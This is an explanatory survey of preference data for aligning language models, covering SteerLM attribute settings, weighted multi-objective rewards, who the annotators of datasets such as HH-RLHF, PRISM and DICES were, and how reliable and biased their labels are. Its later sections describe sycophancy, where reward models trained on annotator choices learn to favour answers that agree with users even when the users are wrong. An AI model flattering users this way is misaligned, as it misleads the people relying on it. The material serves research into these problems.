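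To test the toxicity setting, Dong and colleagues used 100 of the red-team prompts that had drawn the worst responses in Anthropic's collection. An automatic classifier gave the answers an average toxicity score of 0.063 at a setting of 0, and the score rose steadily to 0.104 at a setting of 9. Even at 9, the answers were far from the most toxic text a model could write. OpenAssistant's moderators had removed much of the abuse from the main dataset, so the predictor was probably trained on few examples that deserved a 9.

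Raising the humor setting tended to change the model's responses abruptly rather than gradually. When asked for a joke with humor at 6 or below, the model replied that it didn't know any. When asked how to spend a day, it gave a long list of activities at low settings. At 6 it added a quip about brushing your teeth, and at 9 it gave no advice, only the one-line joke in the training example above.

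The meaning of the numbers also depends on the data that defined them. HelpSteer's researchers normally set verbosity and complexity to 4. HelpSteer2's responses were about three times as long, and a setting of 2 gave better answers. A developer who retrains a model on new ratings may have to find the right settings again.

The effect of combining settings is harder to judge. A teacher might want a persuasive explanation with a mistake in it for students to find, and request a helpfulness of 4 with a correctness of 0. Almost no examples in HelpSteer2 have this combination of scores. A model trained on it might follow one label and ignore the other, or do something else, and NVIDIA's tests don't cover this case.

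The formula for SteerLM 2.0 suggests that the ideal response to the teacher's request might be a mediocre explanation, neither persuasive nor clearly wrong, unless the SFT model strongly favours other answers. Suppose the reward model always predicts the same score for helpfulness and correctness, and multiply the separate probabilities of a 4 for helpfulness and a 0 for correctness. An answer with a predicted 2 on both scales then gets a probability several hundred times as high as one with a predicted 3 on both, because it is the least bad match for two contradictory requests. Both probabilities are tiny, but rescaling preserves only their relative sizes.

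### Letting users weight several rewards

Users can request a combination of scores that no answer could have. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), a different team from HelpSteer's, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and almost no length. They argue that SteerLM may respond unpredictably to such requests.

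Their alternative, directional preference alignment, has the user set the relative importance of each quality instead of a target level. With two qualities, the reward is

R = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

where the squares of the two weights sum to 1. Suppose one answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 70 and 40. A user who cares only about helpfulness sets the weights to 1 and 0, and the longer answer wins by 80 to 70. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, it scores 64 − 42 = 22, and the shorter answer wins with 56 − 24 = 32.

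To train the assistant, the researchers put a prompt and randomly chosen weights in its input, had it generate several responses, and kept the one with the highest R. They fine-tuned the assistant on the responses they kept and repeated the process. They report that in tests on Mistral 7B, users could trade helpfulness against brevity while the model stayed competitive with DPO.

Every choice of weights has some best available answer, so users cannot make impossible requests. But a weight can only push towards more or less of a quality. A user who wants medium-length answers can request a verbosity of 2 from SteerLM, whereas with weights they would have to experiment until the length was right.

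An older approach, rewarded soups, trains one model for each reward and averages the models' parameters in the proportions the user chooses. This requires storing several models and merging them again whenever the user changes the proportions.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model from some of the same researchers. ArmoRM also weights several rewards but doesn't let the user set the weights. It learned from eight datasets to predict 19 scores, such as honesty, safety and verbosity. A small additional network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt. It could, for instance, give safety a large weight for a dangerous request and a very small one for a mathematics problem.

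Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and the weights can't be negative, so any mixture would have favoured long answers. The researchers therefore corrected each score with

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

choosing λ separately for each quality so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the average advantage of long answers, including any part of it that they had earned by being better.

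ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from and 89.3 for an NVIDIA model more than 40 times its size. The main comparison has no version with fixed weights, so it can't show how much of the gain came from adapting the weights to the prompt. Researchers can also combine ArmoRM's scores for individual qualities by hand. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes pairs of these scores to produce preferences for training, then tests the resulting models partly on qualities left out of the mixture.

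| Method | Who sets the balance | What they set | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | The user | A level for each quality | Some combinations are rare or impossible |
| Rewarded soups | The user | The weight of each reward | One model to train and store per reward |
| Directional preference alignment | The user | The weight of each reward | No direct way to request a particular level |
| ArmoRM | A network that reads the prompt | The weight of each reward | The user has no say |

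### Labels compared with plain instructions

A user can also ask for a short answer without jargon. In 2023 many open models followed such instructions poorly, so numerical settings were more attractive than they are now.

In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that words might work better than numbers. They had GPT-3.5 sort responses to HH-RLHF prompts into four categories, then trained two versions of a small model on the results. One version's input included a phrase such as "Harmless and very helpful", and the other's included the same judgement written as "harmful:0,helpful:2", in the style of SteerLM.

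When the labels were phrases such as "very helpful", the number of harmless and very helpful responses rose by 49% over training, and the number of harmful ones fell by half. When the labels were numbers, as in "helpful:2", the model also became less harmful, but by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer or changing the subject. A model learns something about the meaning of "very helpful" in pretraining, but it has to learn the meaning of "helpful:2" from scratch. The researchers used an adapted version of SteerLM, so their result is better evidence about the format of the labels than about NVIDIA's full recipe.

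In the more recent *Steerable by Design* (2026), Castillo, Liu and colleagues mainly studied Mancelle, a model that receives descriptions of the desired text through a separate channel from the start of pretraining. For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, on 361,018 conversations in which each answer included an unrelated concept.

One version received the concept as a written instruction, while the other received a SteerLM-style list of up to four short labels, each with a level from 0 to 10. A language model used a scale from 0 to 2 to rate how strongly each concept appeared in answers to new prompts. The quality column combines fluency with how well the answer followed the prompt.

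| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, plain prompting | 0.45 | 1.39 |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained with SteerLM-style labels | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained with written instructions | 1.61 | 1.35 |
| Mancelle 3B | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, plain prompting | 1.19 | 1.70 |
| SmolLM3 3B, plain prompting | 1.21 | 1.62 |

Without any steering, Pythia scored just under 0.3, so plain prompting barely affected it. Training with labels helped a lot, but training on the same conversations with written instructions helped considerably more. Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, two small models with much more extensive training, did slightly better with a plain prompt than Pythia did with labels, and their responses were of higher quality.

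The test favored the written instructions over the labels. As Castillo and colleagues point out, the instructions had the same form in training and testing. The labels only approximated each concept, because software picked the four features whose descriptions most resembled it. The labels were also not human ratings, and most of the concepts were topics, such as electrical connections, where the exact level matters less than it does for verbosity. The results therefore don't show that asking for "a slightly shorter answer" works better than lowering a verbosity setting from 3 to 2.

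Labels did hold up better than plain prompting in one test, in which the researchers searched for extra text that would make a model drop the concept. The SteerLM-style version of Pythia kept 73% of its effect, while plain prompting on Qwen2.5 kept only 26%. But the version trained with written instructions kept 85%, so the extra training may matter more here than the labels.

Most users of a capable assistant can probably change the style of an answer just by asking. Numerical settings still suit developers who want every answer in a product to be roughly the same length, or who want to train a model on many mediocre examples without teaching it to imitate them.

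### Adjusting style and adjusting values

Dong and colleagues say that users can adjust SteerLM's "value system", and give humor and tolerance of toxicity as examples. The phrase covers both style and values. The user is usually the best judge of style, which is how the assistant expresses an answer. Changing values alters which considerations count and how much, so it can change the advice itself and may affect other people.

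For example, a user asks whether their elderly father, who has started to fall at home, should move into a care home. Lower verbosity gives a shorter answer, and lower complexity gives simpler words. Neither setting controls how much weight the answer gives to the father's independence relative to his safety. One answer could favour independence and another safety, and both could reasonably get the same five HelpSteer scores. If the scores don't distinguish the two answers, a model can't learn from them to offer users that choice. It would need data that record which value each answer favours.

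The quality settings also contain value judgements, though the user can't see them. If most annotators found cautious advice more helpful, a helpfulness setting of 4 will tend to produce cautious advice. A user who lowers the setting is requesting a worse answer by the annotators' standard, not bolder advice of equal quality.

Weighted rewards come closer to adjustable values when one of the rewards is safety, because its weight determines how much helpfulness the assistant should give up to avoid harm. In ArmoRM, a network learned to set this weight from ten preference datasets, so the people and language models that labelled those datasets determined this tradeoff in advance.

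Letting users choose has its own risks. SteerLM's settings for toxicity and violence can help users write a villain's lines in a game or test safety filters, but they can also help someone harass people. Dong and colleagues suggest letting users control only some of the attributes unless they can show an acceptable reason to control the rest. The developer would still decide which values users can adjust.

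## Who the annotators are

The labels in a dataset depend partly on who took part, because other people might have rated the same answers differently.

### Size, likeness and evenness

The people who label a dataset are its annotator pool. For training, it matters how many people are in the pool, how closely they resemble a target population such as an assistant's users, and how evenly they share the work.

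Suppose five women and five men label 100 comparisons. One of the men labels 91, and the other nine people label one each. Half of the annotators are women, as in the general population, but women supply only 5% of the labels. A reward model trained on these labels will mostly learn that one man's preferences.

The effective number of annotators puts a figure on this:

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

where each p is one person's share of the labels. Ten people with equal shares give 1 / (10 × 0.01), or 10. In the example, the result is 1 / (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²), or about 1.2.

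A large pool of annotators can still differ from the target population, even if the work is divided evenly among them. If ten thousand volunteers came from one online forum, their individual quirks would largely cancel out, but any preferences the forum's members had in common would remain in the data.

### What OpenAssistant's survey can support

OpenAssistant's organisers surveyed their volunteers through an announcement on the project's Discord channel. Of the 270 respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues give these as figures for the project's annotators, but the respondents were only about 2% of its more than 13,500 contributors.

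The main problem is who saw the announcement, more than the small number of people who responded. If the 270 had been a random sample, the true share of men would probably lie between 85% and 93%. But the announcement reached only people who used the Discord channel and were active at the time. Someone who wrote three replies in February and never came back would probably have missed it.

The survey therefore supports the claim that the active core of the community was mostly young men, but it can't establish the make-up of all contributors. It may give a better picture of who produced a typical label than of who the typical contributor was, because active people were the most likely to answer and also did more of the work. This is a guess, since the published results don't show how much each respondent contributed.

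Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents the values and interests of its few heavy contributors, though they give no figure for how much these people supplied. The respondents did vary in education, motives and knowledge of AI, and 111 of them had never contributed to a community project. Spanish became one of the two main languages because well-known people in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community promoted the project.

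### The pools that companies hired

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) write in *MixDPO* that Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset relies on about 115 annotators, but in the table they cite, 115 is the number of "general workers" in a demographic survey, not a count of all the annotators. The table also lists 28 "select workers", who regularly received Anthropic's most important tasks. The full pool may well have been larger than these 143 people, since *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports 324 workers in Anthropic's red-teaming project alone.

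| Dataset | Annotators | What is known about them | How they shared the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | Mostly young men among 270 respondents | A few heavy contributors |
| HH-RLHF | Unclear; survey covers 143 | US workers; 79% white, 66% with a degree | About 20 people gave about 80% of the data when Anthropic chose its select workers |
| Anthropic's red-team transcripts | 324 | US workers; 79% white, 66% with a degree | About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks |
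| HelpSteer | About 200 | Paid annotators | Unknown |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | US-based and fluent in English | Unknown |

The two Anthropic datasets have identical percentages in the table, probably because both papers used the same survey. The share of workers who were white was close to the US census figure at the time, 75.8%, but the share with a college degree was far from the census figure of 32.9%. Only two of the 143 respondents identified as Hispanic, and only two were 65 or older.

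Some annotators did much more of the work than others, so the pools were effectively smaller than their headcounts. If 20 people supply 80% of the labels, the effective number of annotators can't exceed 31, however many others take part. For the red-team transcripts, the limit is about 78.

Anthropic also put data quality ahead of representativeness when recruiting. It invited only US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, because spot checks had suggested that other workers, including those abroad, produced much worse data. Bai and colleagues say they didn't study this systematically. OpenAI's labelers for an earlier project were more varied in nationality, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that they too were more likely to be white and American.

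NVIDIA's pool of annotators grew fivefold between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. If the annotators had shared the work evenly, each would have rated about 190 responses for HelpSteer and about 70 for HelpSteer2, so one person's habits should matter less in the later dataset. The larger pool was still American, though, and Wang and colleagues removed prompts the annotators weren't expected to understand, which were those containing code or written in languages other than English. With so many annotators, any two of them rarely rated the same responses, so it is hard to tell whether their standards differed.

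### How PRISM links ratings to people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record who gave each rating in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies.

For the UK and the US, PRISM sought samples of at least 300 people each that matched the census in age, gender and ethnicity. These samples were still somewhat skewed, and the skew could only be partly corrected. Elsewhere, PRISM ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas meant to give each world region a similar number of participants. Equal numbers make regions easier to compare, but they don't make the sample representative of the world, because regions differ greatly in population. Participants were born in 75 countries, but the full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

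Each participant began with a survey about their background and experience with language models, in which they were asked to describe their values in a few sentences. They also wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, and used sliders to rate how important they found qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety.

Participants then held about six conversations each. They were asked for two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which then gave two answers at each turn.

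At the end, participants rated the winning model on the same qualities as in the survey, said which of these qualities had influenced their choice, and wrote comments. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer because they wanted to know what participants themselves preferred.

The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses. A code links each rating to the participant's survey, so a researcher can compare what one person said they wanted with what they chose, or train a model on some participants and test it on others. Because everyone had a similar number of conversations, no small group dominates the data.

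### What PRISM found about groups and individuals

Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how each personal trait changed the chance of raising each topic. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of these effects were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region did.

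The groups still asked about many of the same topics. When the researchers looked at small clusters of similar prompts, 84% had at least as varied a mix of people as random assignment would produce. One cluster, about whether God exists, included seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Even people who asked the same thing disagreed about the answers, so differences in topic can't explain all the differences in ratings.

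Some models ranked quite differently from group to group. Compared with the overall ranking of 21 models, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 people couldn't reliably separate the top ten models. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and badly in free conversation, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

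The last analysis examined what happens when a small group of participants chooses one model for everyone. The researchers drew a group at random, found the model its members rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. They repeated this many times with different kinds of groups.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited others poorly. In the US sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people made better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but those choices left non-white participants worse off.

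An average can hide such a loss. Suppose 75 people rate model A at 80 and model B at 70, while 25 others rate them at 40 and 60. Model A has the higher average, 70 against 67.5, although the 25 people each rate it 20 points below model B.

In the US sample, the most popular model was the favourite 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still preferred another model in most cases. They saw only one answer from each model, of about 50 words or fewer, so some who chose another model may have disliked that one answer rather than the model in general.

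### Different raters, same conversations

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so differences between groups' ratings partly reflect differences between their conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by having every rater judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers.

For the DICES-350 dataset, researchers recruited 123 people in the US, aiming for a balance of age groups and of racial and ethnic groups. They removed 19 who had rushed or given the same label to everything, which left 104 raters, with 13 to 25 from each racial or ethnic group. Each person answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe". The 36,400 overall ratings were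 about 60% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Some groups of raters agreed among themselves more than others, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a standard measure of reliability. By the share of raters who gave the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Both measures cover only agreement within a group, so they don't show which group was stricter.

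A comparison with Google's safety experts showed most clearly how labels depend on who does the rating. The experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. They chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe" in 30%, or about 105 conversations, and the reverse in 4%. A model trained on the majority labels would therefore learn to accept those 105 conversations.

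This reflects expertise, or a particular job, more than demographics. The experts came from the team that writes rating guidelines, and they may have applied rules that other people didn't know or didn't agree with. Majority voting also matters, because it labels a conversation safe even if 40 of the 104 raters called it unsafe.

### How little a group says about a person

A real difference between groups can be almost useless for predicting what one person will choose. Suppose two groups of equal size score an answer, with averages of 60 and 65 and a standard deviation of 25 within each group. Knowing someone's group then explains about 1% of the variance in scores. A random member of the higher-scoring group gives a higher score than a random member of the other group only about 56% of the time. Across hundreds of people, though, a gap of five points could easily change which model ranks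 first.

In PRISM, most of the estimated effects of identity on conversation topic weren't significant. The qualities participants reported valuing in the survey were only weakly correlated with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversation, the available models or the task design may be responsible. But if people's own statements predict their choices poorly, their age or gender is unlikely to predict them much better.

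Participants also disagreed about how much a model should reflect their values. The average rating was 54 out of 100, with answers spread widely on both sides. Nearly everyone rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as important, with averages of 86 to 89.

All this is a good argument against guessing one user's preferences from their demographics, but a much weaker one against recruiting a varied pool of annotators. A varied pool would matter even if people differed only as individuals. Demographic quotas would then be a rough way to avoid missing people whose experiences the rest of the pool doesn't share.

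### Does the pool change the trained model?

In theory, the effect of the mix of annotators depends on whether groups want different things or want the same thing to different degrees. Suppose that 70% of one group and 40% of another prefer cautious advice to bold advice. If each group supplies half the labels, 55% of the labels favour caution, and a reward model gives the cautious answer a reward about 0.2 higher. If the first group supplies only 10% of the labels, 43% favour caution, and the bold answer gets a reward about 0.3 higher, so RLHF would push the assistant towards bold advice instead.

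If 60% of one group and 55% of the other had preferred caution, a majority would have preferred it in any mix of the two, and changing the mix would have affected only the size of that majority.

Evidence from real training is thinner. Imai and colleagues used DPO to train a model with one billion parameters on PRISM, and separately on Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,196 annotators. For comparisons kept out of training, they calculated

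margin = ln P(chosen response) − ln P(rejected response)

A higher margin means that the model favours the annotator's choice more strongly. Margins varied a good deal with the annotator's level of education, and groups with fewer comparisons tended to have lower margins. This fits the idea that a model learns less about people who supply fewer labels. However, each test used only 425 comparisons, so the averages for the smallest groups are based on very few comparisons. The researchers also never changed who was in the training data, so the low margins might instead reflect harder prompts.

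One version of DPO, which allows the strength of preferences to vary, raised the margins for PRISM's demographic groups without using any information about those groups. This is encouraging, but a model can also raise its margin by separating the same two answers more sharply, without agreeing with annotators more often.

Aroyo and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and others in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from raters in neither group, and the differences affected how models performed. Detecting toxic comments is a narrower task than being a helpful assistant, so the effect on an assistant could be larger or smaller.

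A cleaner experiment would give the same comparisons to two groups, train a reward model on each group's labels, and count how often the two models disagreed. It would also train two reward models on labels from random halves of a single group, to show how much disagreement arises by chance. DICES has the repeated labels for such a test, but 350 conversations are very few for training, and its raters judged safety rather than which answer was better.

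The instructions annotators receive may matter as much as who they are. Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers and clients often decide which values annotators should apply. PRISM let participants use their own standards, so their ratings may differ more from person to person than those in a dataset with detailed rules, such as HelpSteer2.

### Pay, consent and privacy

Pay affects both whether people join and how much they work. For red-teaming, Anthropic paid workers on Mechanical Turk $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or at least $15 to $19 an hour. It paid workers on Upwork, a site for freelancers, $20 an hour. The rates were similar, but only the Mechanical Turk workers earned more by working faster. About half of Anthropic's select workers came from each site, yet those from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons each week.

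The content of the work can also affect which annotators stay. Anthropic warned its workers that red-teaming could be upsetting and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. As a result, the people who kept judging harm may have been those less easily disturbed by it.

Companies have often made demographic surveys anonymous to protect workers. OpenAI's survey for its summarisation project was also optional, and the company made clear that the answers wouldn't affect anyone's job. Because these surveys are anonymous, nobody can match a worker's answers to their labels. Anthropic's survey, for example, found that 79% of respondents were white, but it can't show whether white workers chose different responses from others.

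DICES and PRISM made that connection with participants' consent. The DICES raters answered questions about themselves only after finishing their ratings, and could decline any question. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. They replaced participants' names with codes, checked the text for personal details and banned users of the dataset from trying to identify anyone.

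The PRISM paper acknowledges that some risk of identification remains. A participant's age, religion, country of birth and country of residence might together fit only one person in a small community. Anyone who recognised that person could then read their conversations about abortion or their family. The same details make PRISM useful for studying differences between people.

Privacy rules can also remove certain tasks from a dataset. NVIDIA told HelpSteer2's annotators to skip any sample that contained personal information such as a name, address or phone number. A request to improve a real CV would usually be skipped, because it would usually contain all three.

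## How reliable the labels are

Two people with the same background can label a response differently, and so can one person on two different days. A preference dataset stores all these differences in the same form, as conflicting labels. They have at least four possible causes:

- Careless error: an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button.
- Systematic bias: many annotators reward the same irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.
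- Real disagreement: annotators understand both responses and want different things.
- No opinion: an annotator doesn't care which response wins but has to pick one.

All of these except real disagreement are label noise, because the labels don't reflect the annotator's considered judgement.

### One split, four explanations

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 60 choose A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that best fits these labels is

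ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

regardless of what caused the split. The last column of the table shows how often people would repeat their answer if they judged the pair again without remembering the first time.

| Explanation | Share choosing A | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, but 40% of labels are flipped at random | 60% | 52% |
| 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B | 60% | 100% |
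| 20% prefer A, and 80% have no opinion and answer at random | 60% | 60% |
| A's confident tone sways 60%, and the rest prefer B | 60% | 100% |

If 60% of labels favor response A over response B, a reward model trained on them learns a gap of 0.405, the log of 60/40, whether the split comes from labeling errors or real disagreement. If everyone actually prefers A, the gap should be large. If 40% of users really want B, an assistant might do better to ask a question or offer both.

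If each pair has only one label, researchers can't see whether people disagree about it. Labels from 100 people would show any disagreement but not its cause. Asking the same people again helps to separate stable opinions from random answers, but it can't expose a bias, because someone swayed by a confident tone once will probably be swayed again. To find such a bias, researchers have to change the tone while keeping the facts the same, or ask an expert to check the facts.

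Few datasets contain repeated judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The test was small, but it suggests that a large share of slight preferences would change if people judged the same responses again.

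### Measuring agreement between annotators

Most dataset makers measure agreement between annotators. The simplest measure is the share of items that two annotators label identically, but people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weights, which square the distance between two scores. A 0 against a 4 then counts 16 times as much as a 0 against a 1. The formula is

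κ = 1 − (observed average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators rate the helpfulness of four responses.

| Response | First annotator | Second annotator | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The observed average squared difference is 0.5. Pairing each of the first annotator's scores with each of the second's gives 16 pairs. Their average squared difference is 5, which is the average expected by chance, so κ = 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9.

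Now suppose the responses are all good, and the annotators give them 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4, 4, 3, 4. The observed average is still 0.5, but the average expected by chance is only 0.375, so κ is −0.33. The scores are just as close as before, but the annotators disagree about which response is worse. Kappa therefore depends on how varied the responses are as well as on how carefully people rate them.

### How HelpSteer2 raised its agreement

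NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset contains ratings of five qualities. Wang and colleagues report the raters' agreement (kappa) at three stages, which shows what it can take to reach high agreement.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After quality control | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
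| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Coherence has one of the lowest final values partly because nearly all the responses were coherent, as in the second example above.

Some of the improvement came from better instructions. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified difficult points, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation and how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. At least two people reviewed each annotation. Scale AI also removed the work of annotators whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others, which probably excluded careless people but may also have excluded careful people with unusual standards.

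The rest came from selecting ratings that agreed. Three people rated each response at first. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and the dataset kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Suppose the first three scores are 0, 3 and 4, and the next two are 1 and 4. The dataset keeps 3, 4 and 4, which raises the average from 2.4 to 3.67 and leaves no record that two of the five people thought the response was poor.

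This procedure raises agreement automatically, because the three closest of five scores would agree better than chance even if all five people had rated at random. Wang and colleagues then dropped both responses to a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either one differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the samples and raised kappa from 0.706 to 0.791 without anyone rating more carefully. In total, NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations.

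It is hard to say how much of the earlier rise, from 0.465 to 0.706, reflects better judgement. NVIDIA could have found out by asking new annotators to rate a random sample under the final instructions and keeping every rating.

Wang and colleagues filtered the data because their early experiments suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. Noisy scores can make it harder for a model to learn what earns a high rating. They acknowledged that some differences come from subjectivity or personal preference, and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data. A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2 also had new prompts and better responses, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the filtering helped.

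### Biases that annotators share

High agreement doesn't rule out bias, because annotators who share a bias will agree with each other. Length bias is the best-known example. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 29,347 ratings from PRISM, on a scale of 1 to 100. They compared each person's ratings within a conversation and adjusted for which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how the rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation.

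| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Ratings were more strongly associated with an answer's length than with its relevance, though software measured relevance only roughly. People also tended to judge longer answers as more factual. Their judgments of factuality were almost unrelated to an answer's density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much information it contains for its length.

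Part of the 5.56-point effect of length may reflect good judgement rather than bias. The typical answer had only 57 words, so a longer one often had room for something useful. When both answers came from the same model, the effect fell to 1.84 points. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight.

A confident tone is harder to defend as a measure of quality. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowdworkers and experts found in answers from models told to write more or less assertively. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors and inconsistencies in the assertive answers. The instructions also changed more than tone, since 24% of the less assertive answers had a refusal problem, compared with 3.5% normally. But crowdworkers also missed more of these errors in answers they themselves rated as more assertive.

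Annotators may also prefer answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred. Annotators also favored truthful responses, and agreement is often appropriate, such as when the user is right.

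*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated users' claims by whether they deserved agreement. A language model graded both the claims and the responses, and its grades matched the human majority on 275 of 299 test items. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

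| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much weaker where the user's moral claim was invalid. In Chatbot Arena, it was stronger for such claims. For example, a visitor who defends reading a partner's private messages is more likely to vote for the model that takes their side. This may be because visitors judge answers to their own prompts, which could make flattery more effective, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. In Community Alignment, the two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable response about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets.

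Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't generally prefer flattery. But if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, annotators will usually be right to prefer responses that agree with the user, and a reward model trained on those choices may reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

### Labels without an opinion behind them

An annotator who has no preference still has to give an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers put great effort into combining preferences without first checking whether the labels are preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave largely unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

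Ghafouri and colleagues divide labels into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real preference.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind. It carries some information but may change with the wording.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, for example when someone misunderstands it or doesn't read the response.
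- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings.

They accept that many comparisons are easy and produce genuine preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. They worry more about value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

An analysis of PRISM compared 683 pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly identical material. In 136 pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median annotator's scores differed by that much in 56% of their pairs. The overall rate is lower, so annotators with many such pairs must have been much more consistent than those with few.

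They also examined 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a model's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

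These results show that some labels carry almost no information, but not how many. All 44 cases were chosen because their scores conflicted, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes can't be generalized to the rest of PRISM's ratings. The researchers also had to infer what the annotators were thinking. PRISM showed several answers side by side, so someone might reasonably rate the same greeting lower next to friendlier ones.

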